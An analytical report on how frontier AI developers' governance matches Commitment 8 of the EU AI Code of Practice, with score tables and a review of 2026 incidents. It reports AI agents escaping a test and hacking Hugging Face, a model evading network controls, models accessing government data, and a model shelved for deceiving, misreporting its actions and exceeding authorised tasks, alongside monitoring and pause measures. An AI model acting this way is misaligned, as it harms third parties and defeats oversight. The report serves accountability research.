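| Naver | 18 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| xAI | 16 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 15 | 10 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 12 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Magic | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Cohere | 7 | 10 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 20 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
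| Best | 75 (combined) | 75 | 75 | 90 | 50 | 90 | 90 | 75 |

G42's second place needs a caveat, because SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, as the study discloses. Still, readers can check the details behind some of its marks. G42 lists the members of its Frontier AI Governance Board: the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. Judging by their titles, none of them runs research or sells a product. G42 also promises internal audits alongside its annual external one, but both check whether the company follows its own policy, not whether the policy is good enough.

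The 75% score for Anthropic's risk officer looks generous. The criterion calls for an executive who makes sure the risk process runs properly but does not own the risk, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the decisions or checks them.

Smaller or less prominent developers often score highest. A company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria, including eight of the 20 governance criteria. Naver, a South Korean company, gives the final decision to its board or the board's risk committee, which on paper is stronger than OpenAI's arrangement. The leading laboratories may have something to learn from these companies, though the study also suggests that an ambitious document may be easier to publish when nobody is pressing the company to carry it out.

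On culture, the order is quite different:

| Developer | Culture overall | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 63 | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| xAI | 58 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| G42 | 47 | 50 | 0 | 90 |
| NVIDIA | 37 | 25 | 75 | 10 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 10 | 10 | 75 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Amazon | 17 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 12 | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| Magic | 12 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
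| Naver | 8 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Cohere | 7 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Meta | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

xAI comes second here because it promises protection for whistleblowers and writes that it takes safety seriously. Yet by its own account its policy does not explicitly prohibit dismissal, demotion or legal action. NVIDIA earned its 75% for risk culture with regular safety drills and interviews in which engineers are asked about early warning signs. These are real practices that an outsider could ask to see. A statement that safety matters costs a company almost nothing, and "tone from the top" gives credit mainly for such statements.

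### Matching the scores to Commitment 8

Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble parts of the Code and leave a full matching to future work. For Commitment 8, the match looks roughly like this:

| Part of Commitment 8 | SaferAI's criteria | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight (8.1) | Board committee, other oversight body | The Code accepts either, but SaferAI averages the two |
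| Ownership (8.1) | Risk owner, escalation after an incident | The Code looks to executives in research or product, but SaferAI accepts any designated executive |
| Support and monitoring (8.1) | Risk officer, advisory committee, people who can challenge management | The Code's presumption needs an executive outside research and product |
| Assurance (8.1) | Internal audit, outside audit | The Code adds a report to the directors |
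| Resources (8.2) | No separate criterion | SaferAI mentions staffing only for the risk officer |
| Risk culture (8.3) | Tone, risk culture, speaking up | SaferAI has nothing on incentives |
| No direct counterpart | Release procedure, management risk committee, risk tracking, reporting to management and the board, central risk team, transparency | The release procedure falls under Measure 4.2 |

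Just over 70% of the weight in the governance score goes to criteria that correspond to parts of Commitment 8. The remaining criteria can change a company's score a lot. For example, G42 scores 90% for its management risk committee, which the Code does not call for, while nine of the twelve developers score zero on that criterion. The score leaves out almost all of Measure 8.2, so readers cannot use it to judge whether a developer gives its safety staff enough people or computing power.

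Averaging the scores causes a further distortion. OpenAI scores 90% for its board committee and 0% for a second oversight body, so its overall oversight score is 45%. Anthropic scores 25% and 75%, for an average of 50%. But the Code describes the kind of committee OpenAI has, and doesn't require a second oversight body from a company that already has a good one.

The ranking changes in a rough recalculation that gives equal weight to the scores for risk owner, risk officer, internal audit and the better of the two oversight criteria. Anthropic still leads with 56%, but Microsoft moves from fourth to second with 40%. OpenAI is third with 25% and Naver fourth with 22.5%. G42 drops from second to joint fifth, level with NVIDIA at 12.5%. Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Magic and Cohere are all below 10%. These figures depend on the same marks, so they aren't compliance scores either, but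 they follow the Code's four arrangements more closely.

Even this version can misclassify a role. Cohere's chief executive delegates authority over risk to its Chief Scientist, and the study gives partial credit for that under "executive risk officer". If the Chief Scientist runs research, the role would count towards risk ownership under the Code, and the Chief Scientist could not be the executive who monitors risk.

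### The Future of Life Institute's comparison

The Future of Life Institute summarised eight companies' arrangements beside quotes or paraphrases of the Code. It did not score the companies in this comparison. Four of them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, have signed the Code or its safety chapter. The others are Meta and three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, for which the institute found no published framework. The comparison omits Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, so it covers only four of the seven large signatories.

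The Institute words the Code more strictly than the drafters did. It writes that signatories "will" give oversight to a specific board committee or independent body, "will" designate a member of management to support and monitor risk management, and "will" designate an assurance role such as a head of internal audit. In the Code, these are three of the four arrangements that earn the presumption, and a company may satisfy Measure 8.1 in another way. So although xAI has no identified oversight body, the public evidence does not establish that it has broken its commitment. xAI has not shown that it qualifies for the presumption, nor has it published an alternative.

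The paraphrase is also too lenient in one place, because it omits the condition that the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product. The Institute could therefore compare Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer with the requirement without asking whether the officer is independent. The comparison has no row for ownership and instead covers it under decision-making, where Google's councils and Meta's leadership team seem to be the ones managing the risk from day to day.

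The Institute labels its governance entries for Google as coming from version 2.0 of the framework, although the column is headed version 3.0. Stelling and colleagues compared the two versions and found that Google had removed its three named councils from version 3.0, leaving only an "appropriate governance function". The Institute therefore credits Google with details that the company had deleted by September 2025.

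SaferAI made a similar mistake. In its table of changes, it records that Google dropped the three councils, but in its summary of Google's strengths, it still praises the company for having them.

The comparison is part of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), whose reviewers judged that companies' practices fell below the Code's standard. They stressed the gap between companies' published governance frameworks and what the companies actually do. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) describes the reviewers as an independent panel of experts. Five companies answered the Institute's survey for that edition, so the panel had some evidence from outside the frameworks.

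A later edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, added Mistral. It grades companies on the US scale from A+ to F.

| Developer | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, 2026 | Governance and accountability, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C- |
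| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

These grades are only loosely related to Commitment 8, because the overall grade also covers current harms, information sharing and plans for much more capable systems. But the best developer earned only a B for governance, and four of the nine failed.

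The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* takes a more generous approach, counting a relevant quotation from a company's documents as evidence that a measure has some precedent in the industry. It found such quotations from at least five companies for most of the measures in a draft of the Code. That was useful during drafting, when companies could object that a proposal was unrealistic, but it does not mean that five companies comply. The Initiative warns against reading its report as an indication of legal compliance.

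### Why the comparisons disagree

Google DeepMind is the clearest case, ranking tenth of twelve for governance in SaferAI's study but third in both editions of the Institute's index. This is partly because SaferAI scored a version of Google DeepMind's framework that named no councils. The two organisations also looked at different evidence. SaferAI read only the frameworks, not research papers or model cards (documents companies publish about a particular model). The Institute's panel considered a much wider range, including survey answers, and Google publishes a lot of safety research.

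Meta's scores show the same effect in reverse. SaferAI gives Meta 21% overall and Google 20%, whereas the Institute puts Google well ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta commits more explicitly to modelling how harm could occur and to monitoring models after release, while Google relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". A company that does careful work but promises little will therefore look better in the Institute's index than in SaferAI's study, which gives higher scores for firm written promises.

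Sometimes the Institute and SaferAI differ only in how they classify the same fact. For Anthropic, the Institute includes only the audit of the security programme in its audit row. It lists the roughly annual outside review of Anthropic's procedural commitments under transparency. SaferAI counts that review as an outside audit and gives Anthropic 75% for it.

### What a low score shows

Stelling and colleagues argue that companies should publish the practices the study scored, so a low score means that the framework, "taken at face value, likely describes inadequate risk management". That is a reasonable verdict on a document meant to reassure the public, but a low score is much weaker evidence that a company falls short of the Code. A signatory may publish only a summary and give the full framework to the AI Office, it may meet Measure 8.1 through arrangements that SaferAI did not score,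 and many of its duties apply only "as appropriate". Semafor's headline on the July 2025 scores also goes further than the study, because it refers to AI companies' risk management "practices" when SaferAI had scored documents.

High scores can mislead, because SaferAI checked whether a process appears in the framework. G42's 90% for outside audit therefore doesn't measure how good its auditors are. Companies may also fail to do what they wrote. The study's example is xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised to share evaluation results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), one study found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights.

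Signatories have little reason to keep secret who is responsible for risk, since describing these roles gives competitors almost nothing and publishing a risk officer's title seems unlikely to weaken a safeguard. A signatory that leaves the roles out of its published framework has probably either not defined them or not thought them worth mentioning, and the AI Office can find out which by reading the full text. METR lists accountability among the elements that published frameworks have in common, so a developer that omits it is departing from its peers as well as from the Code.

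### Developer by developer

The next table marks each part of Commitment 8 as stated, partly stated or not found in the developer's framework, its other published policies and, where relevant, official filings. "Stated" means an outsider can tell who has the responsibility or what the practice is. "Partly" means an important piece is missing. "Not found" means the documents don't mention the part, or use only phrases such as "appropriate governance function" that could refer to almost anyone. The marks cover only the duty, not the stricter arrangements that earn the presumption. Where a cell has two marks, the first is for 10 July 2025 and the second for the latest confirmed version.

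| Developer | Oversight | Ownership | Support and monitoring | Assurance | Resources | Risk culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stated | Partly | Stated | Partly | Partly | Stated |
| OpenAI | Stated | Partly | Stated | Partly | Not found | Partly → Stated |
| Microsoft | Not found | Stated | Partly | Partly | Not found | Stated |
| G42 | Not found | Not found | Stated | Partly | Not found | Partly |
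| NVIDIA | Not found | Partly | Partly | Not found | Not found | Partly |
| Google | Partly → Not found | Not found | Partly → Not found | Not found | Not found | Partly |
| Amazon | Not found | Partly | Not found | Partly | Not found | Not found |
| Meta | Not found | Partly | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| xAI | Not found | Not found → Partly | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found → Partly |
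| Mistral | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

The main reasons for the marks are:

- Anthropic gives its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the Responsible Scaling Officer defined roles, but no research or product executive owns the risk, and the yearly outside review covers only procedure.
- OpenAI has a board-level committee and an advisory group with clear tasks, but describes the people who accept the risk only as "leadership".
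- Microsoft makes particular executives responsible and refers to independent internal audit, but gives no board committee a role in AI risk.
- G42 lists the members of the body that watches over risk and commits to audits, but mentions neither directors nor risk owners.
- NVIDIA has teams with the authority to intervene and runs safety drills, but names no executive, auditor or board committee.
- Google had named councils in July 2025 and has since removed them from its framework.
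- Amazon sends any test result above its danger threshold to the senior vice president for model development, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel, but has no stated monitor or board role.
- Meta has its research and product teams review the results before an unidentified leadership team decides.
- xAI has designated risk owners and made a limited whistleblower promise, but identifies nobody to monitor them, audit them or oversee the whole.
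- Mistral has published no framework.

No developer is rated "stated" for assurance, because no framework or policy promises the directors an independent report on whether risk management is adequate. The resources column is even emptier. Anthropic's "partly" there is based on a single phrase about sufficient resources, which was already in its 2025 policy.

Some marks were close calls. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a committee without a named executive, so it would not qualify for the presumption, but its tasks are clear enough to count as stated. Microsoft's mark for ownership is the most debatable, because its risk owners are the executives who govern AI, whereas under the Code the first candidates would be those who build and sell it. Amazon's reporting line is closer to the Code's aim, because the head of model development hears of problems directly, but Amazon does not make that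 person responsible for managing the risk.

### Who moved, and in which direction

Google and xAI, both signatories, could have added the four responsibilities when they rewrote their frameworks soon after the Code came out. Google's framework instead became vaguer. Google deleted the councils, made updates to its safety cases (arguments that a model is safe enough) optional, and now allows comparisons with competitors to help justify a release. The public text might be thinner because signatories can put the detail in the confidential version for the AI Office, but Google has not given that explanation. Stelling and colleagues found that the changes came without clear justification. The changelog that the Code requires should at least show the AI Office Google's reasons.

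xAI's direction depends on the starting point. In July 2025 it had only a draft, which the table does not count, so the August framework registers as progress on ownership and culture. Compared with the draft, though, several promises became weaker. The draft committed xAI to external testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. Under the final version xAI "may" notify law enforcement, and the commitment to external testing has gone. xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the ones for cyberattacks.

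OpenAI improved on culture because of its policy on raising concerns, published in January 2026. Its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, added little and does not mention protection from retaliation. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes the framework as explaining how the company's practices align with the Code. That is partly fair for oversight, but on ownership, assurance and resources, the framework does not identify who is responsible or what resources they have.

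Anthropic's marks are unchanged, although its policy has changed a lot. The board now hears of decisions later but must approve some of them, and a board committee for safety and risk has since appeared in the company's stock market filing. That committee makes it much easier for Anthropic to claim the presumption on oversight. SaferAI scored the Responsible Scaling Policy instead of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework because the policy is more comprehensive, but regulators receive the compliance framework. If the marks were based only on what Anthropic has announced about that framework, all four under Measure 8.1 would fall to "not found".

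Meta's marks are the same for both versions of its framework. Meta, G42 and NVIDIA have not signed the Code, so they have no duties under Commitment 8, and their rows show how far each would have to go if it signed. G42 would start from a better position than several signatories.

Microsoft and Amazon have no confirmed revision of their frameworks since February 2025, before the Code was final, so neither framework was written for Commitment 8. Microsoft's still covers more of the commitment than Google's or xAI's, which were revised afterwards. Large companies with established auditors and board committees could probably fill most of their gaps by describing what they already have, so omissions from their frameworks are weaker evidence of a real gap than omissions from xAI's.

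Mistral is the hardest signatory to judge. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, it was among the companies that promised to publish a safety framework, but SaferAI counted it among six that had not done so. Mistral may still be complying fully with the Code, because the Code allows a signatory to keep its framework private in some circumstances, and Commitment 8 applies to Mistral only if it provides a model with systemic risk.

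## Did the arrangements work in the incidents of 2026?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed or confirmed incidents. OpenAI also halted some of its training twice and shelved a model shortly before its planned release. These events make the frameworks easier to judge, because outsiders can compare the written procedures with what the companies did, including who knew, who decided, and who else found out and when. Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, which published several accounts of its response and now faces a lawsuit over the first incident.

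### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of an OpenAI test of hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* dates the recorded activity to 9–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, states that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of the agents only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

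OpenAI's decision procedure was no use during the attack, because it begins with a report on a model and nobody at OpenAI had anything to report.

The weak point was monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs. It had not extended this monitoring to every run in which a model could use tools, and the hacking test was apparently among the runs left out. Whoever owned the risk should have noticed that a test with deliberately reduced safeguards also had less supervision. OpenAI has not identified that person in its posts on the response.

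Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Under the Code, missing the signs would be a failure of support and monitoring, while seeing them and carrying on would be a failure of risk culture, which a better reporting line might not have prevented. No court has tested the allegation.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitoring switched on. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A fix usually does well when a company tests it on the case it was built for, but the replay suggests that a person on duty could have had more than a day to stop the attack.

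### Pausing and restarting

Once OpenAI knew, it stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and then resumed each type of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It announced the two-week pause on 18 August, apparently after the pause had ended.

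OpenAI made a separate decision about Astra, a model in development that had no part in the attack. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, one level above "High". It had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI told the US administration that it planned to delay the release, according to a White House official in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and OpenAI did so. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a written rule producing the promised result, although OpenAI alone judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

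OpenAI has given varying reasons for the two-week pause. In its 18 August post, it cited both the attack and Astra. The same day it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Two weeks later, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused after the incident to harden its training infrastructure. Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave a broader reason in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026): OpenAI had always said it would act if models' capabilities outstripped progress on safety.

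These statements can all be true, but which reason was the main one matters for accountability. If it was Astra, the framework worked roughly as written. If it was the attack, managers probably acted outside the framework, because the published procedure deals with what a model is capable of, not with escapes from a test environment.

On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm for release. OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September use "we" throughout and mention neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board-level Safety and Security Committee. Both bodies may have done what the framework expects. But restarting a run means developing a model further, so under Measure 4.2 of the Code a signatory must have determined that the risk is acceptable.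 An outsider can't tell who at OpenAI made that determination.

Most of the people who explained the pause in public were from research. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, who spoke at a press briefing, and Amelia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, who said that staff could not proceed with their work until training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. This is mildly encouraging on ownership, since the Code calls for research executives to manage the risks of research. Glaese's title is less encouraging because it combines research and safety, which the Code separates. If she were also the executive who monitors risk, OpenAI would lose the presumption on that point, though a title alone doesn't establish what she is responsible for.

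### A new rule and its first test

In August OpenAI also described a new rule for emergencies. When its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an alert. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they "are expected to pause the activity". The rule is much more specific than anything in the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's document for regulators, and it lets people on duty stop a run without waiting for leadership. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the model activity it covers.

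The rule had an early test on 20 September, when a model in training got round OpenAI's network controls and reached the internet. Business Today reported that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to California's complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours before reviewers intervened.

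The two accounts are compatible, because someone can review an alert for a long time without stopping the run. If both are right and the alert was of the most serious kind, the run continued for about an hour and a half longer than the rule allowed. The responders may have had a reason, such as judging the breach minor. It would be useful for OpenAI to publish any such reason, because a 30-minute limit means little if the people on duty can extend it without explaining why.

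OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that in November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop any research task within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that every task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case. Control Room shortens the time between a decision and its effect, but by California's account most of the delay in September came before anyone decided to intervene. The safety case requirement may do more for accountability, because somebody has to approve each case, and that person could be a risk owner of the kind the Code describes.

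### The promised rewrite

On 18 August OpenAI told Axios that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds. In its own post it promised, in softer terms, to "evolve" the document.

By late autumn the result was hard to see. OpenAI's *Safety* page shows no new version among its posts dated 7 October to 9 November. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI updated a different document, the Model Spec, on 29 October. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI's models should behave, so it doesn't help identify which managers answer for a release. On 18 November OpenAI published an account of its safeguards from training to release, but its wording on who reviews decisions is looser than that of the April 2025 procedure.

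OpenAI therefore changed its practice quickly but was slow to change its published rules, which is the better order in an emergency. But three months after announcing that its models had outgrown the framework, OpenAI had apparently not replaced the text that outsiders would use to hold it to account.

Accounts also differ on who was carrying out the framework during this period. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* dates the reported change to the end of July, about two weeks after the attack, and says senior staff in separate teams took over areas such as biology and cyber. OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, had also recently left.

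Putting a senior person in charge of each kind of risk could make ownership clearer. It could also leave nobody with a view of all the risks together, and put assessors in teams with their own launches to worry about. If the Financial Times is right, in the weeks when OpenAI was deciding about Astra, the framework still assigned tasks to a team that no longer existed.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

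On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported its own actions and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do.

Saachi Jain, head of safety systems, explained the delay by saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. Her role in explaining the decision suggests that the safety staff had real influence on it, but outsiders can't tell who made it. OpenAI's leadership may have accepted a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee may have asked for the delay, as its chair testified it had done with earlier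 models, or Jain's own team may have had the authority to decide.

OpenAI's decision was probably a good one. The company gave up a planned launch for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex at a time when it wanted something to show developers. The decision didn't depend on any of the framework's capability thresholds, at least as Jain explained it. The model failed because of its behaviour, while the framework mostly concerns what a model could help someone do. OpenAI seems to have applied a strict release standard that it had not fully written down.

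Jain also said that OpenAI wants development to be safe whether or not it releases a model, but has "an extremely high bar" when it ships one to users (Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*). The July and September incidents both happened inside the company, before any release. Deciding not to release a model doesn't settle whether employees may keep using it, and OpenAI gives models in internal use wider access to the internet, its code and staff messages than models in training have. Measure 4.2 applies to development and use as well as release, so the Code calls for a decision on internal use too.

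### Anthropic and Google

After OpenAI acknowledged the July attack, Anthropic disclosed evidence that its own models had got into real systems during tests, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anadolu Agency reported that the disclosure came on 30 July and covered three organisations, in misconfigured tests dating back to April. The timing suggests that OpenAI's acknowledgement prompted Anthropic to look, which would mean that Anthropic's ordinary monitoring had missed the breaches for up to three months.

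Anthropic's response is easier to connect to particular people. According to Axios, the company's position in mid-August was that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. That was probably its August Risk Report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to approve jointly.

On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It also moved engineers to security work that month. These steps are compatible with the earlier position because they restrict some kinds of testing and training but leave the models in use. However, the Responsible Scaling Policy does not specify who decides to halt or resume an evaluation, unless these steps were part of a plan that followed from a Risk Report.

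Anthropic later delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, by six weeks for its new advanced models. It said the decision was independent of any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic's policy promises a delay in only two narrow situations, both of which depend on what competitors are doing, so this delay probably went beyond what the policy required.

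In September, Google confirmed an incident that had taken place in May. Google's current framework refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders don't know which of its bodies should have heard about the incident and can't ask whether it did.

### Who heard, and how quickly

OpenAI's delay in telling a victim is the longest known. Its models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The company knew about the access in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. It acknowledged the delay at a hearing in October.

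| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Days later, from Hugging Face | 16 July (the public, from Hugging Face) |
| OpenAI: Astra possibly at Critical level | Not a single event | 6 August | 7 August (the public) |
| OpenAI: access to Australian government data | June | August | 10 September (the Australian government) |
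| OpenAI: restart of the large training run | 28 August | Its own decision | 1 September (the public) |
| Anthropic: breaches during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July (the public) |
| Google: incident in May | May | By September | September (the public) |

OpenAI took between ten days and almost six weeks to tell Australia, depending on when in August it found out. Ten days could be reasonable for a company that first has to confirm which system its models reached and what they read, but six weeks would be very hard to defend when the data belonged to a government and, as Rai reports, came from a health system.

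OpenAI was much faster with its finding about Astra, which it announced the next day. In that case, the Preparedness Framework set a threshold and a consequence. For incidents, OpenAI had a section on external reporting in its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, days or weeks before the Australian access. But the company wrote that document mainly for Californian and European law, and the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, not to the Australian government. The public text names nobody in charge of incident response, so it is unclear who was responsible for notifying the Australian government.

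### What the authorities have done

California has taken the strongest public action. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it in November, claiming unfair business practices and a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that the company had made 27 incidents public. If both figures are right, the public had heard of about a third of the cases, though most of the 80 or more may have done no damage.

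Bonta blames an internal culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, and accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies. He also alleges that it thwarted his investigation by answering subpoenas with "just a smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages, as quoted in Smalley's (2026) *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major laboratory had identified. One of the two defendants is the OpenAI Foundation, whose board includes the Safety and Security Committee. If the case goes to trial, the committee's records might become evidence, and the public could learn whether the committee met in July and what it asked for.

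In late August 2026, within weeks of gaining its powers, the European Commission sent binding requests for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. Such a request includes its purpose and a deadline, and a provider can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. These requests are a first step, much milder than restricting a model or fining its provider for breaking its duties.

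California's experience shows that a company could respond to a broad question about safety practices by sending its blog posts. To test Commitment 8, the Commission would do better to ask for a few specific records: the determination behind the restart of 28 August, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation on Astra, and the message that first told a director about Hugging Face. Learning whether OpenAI has these records would itself be informative. The AI Office should also have OpenAI's pre-release report on Astra if the company has released the model in the EU.

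### How much the cases can prove

Companies wrote most of these accounts and had an interest in how they presented events. InfoCom reports that OpenAI cites its pause as a costly choice it made without knowing whether competitors had comparable standards. OpenAI is using that example to argue for common rules, which gives it an interest in making the pause look voluntary and costly. Bonta has the opposite interest, because he has to persuade a court. METR's independent investigation of the July attack, published on 26 August, dealt with the agents' behaviour and reasoning, so it is a poor source on what managers did.

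Outside assessors embedded at OpenAI may not fill the gap soon. When the company announced them in November, a safety researcher pointed out that none of them could read its internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Internal messages are probably the easiest place to find out who made a decision. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

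A good outcome doesn't prove that a procedure works. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield, an invented company, notices on a Sunday that a model has reached the internet. She phones a director she knows, and he persuades the chief executive to stop the run within the hour. The result is good, but Larkfield's audit committee, head of safety and outside reviewers had nothing to do with it, and next time the engineer might not know a director. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's six-week delay could both be cases where sensible people made a decision that their written rules did not call for.

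OpenAI's committee may also have prevented worse incidents that nobody outside the company has heard of, since its chair testified to delays that left no public trace. A list of public incidents leaves out the ones that were prevented, so it makes a company's arrangements look worse than a full record would.
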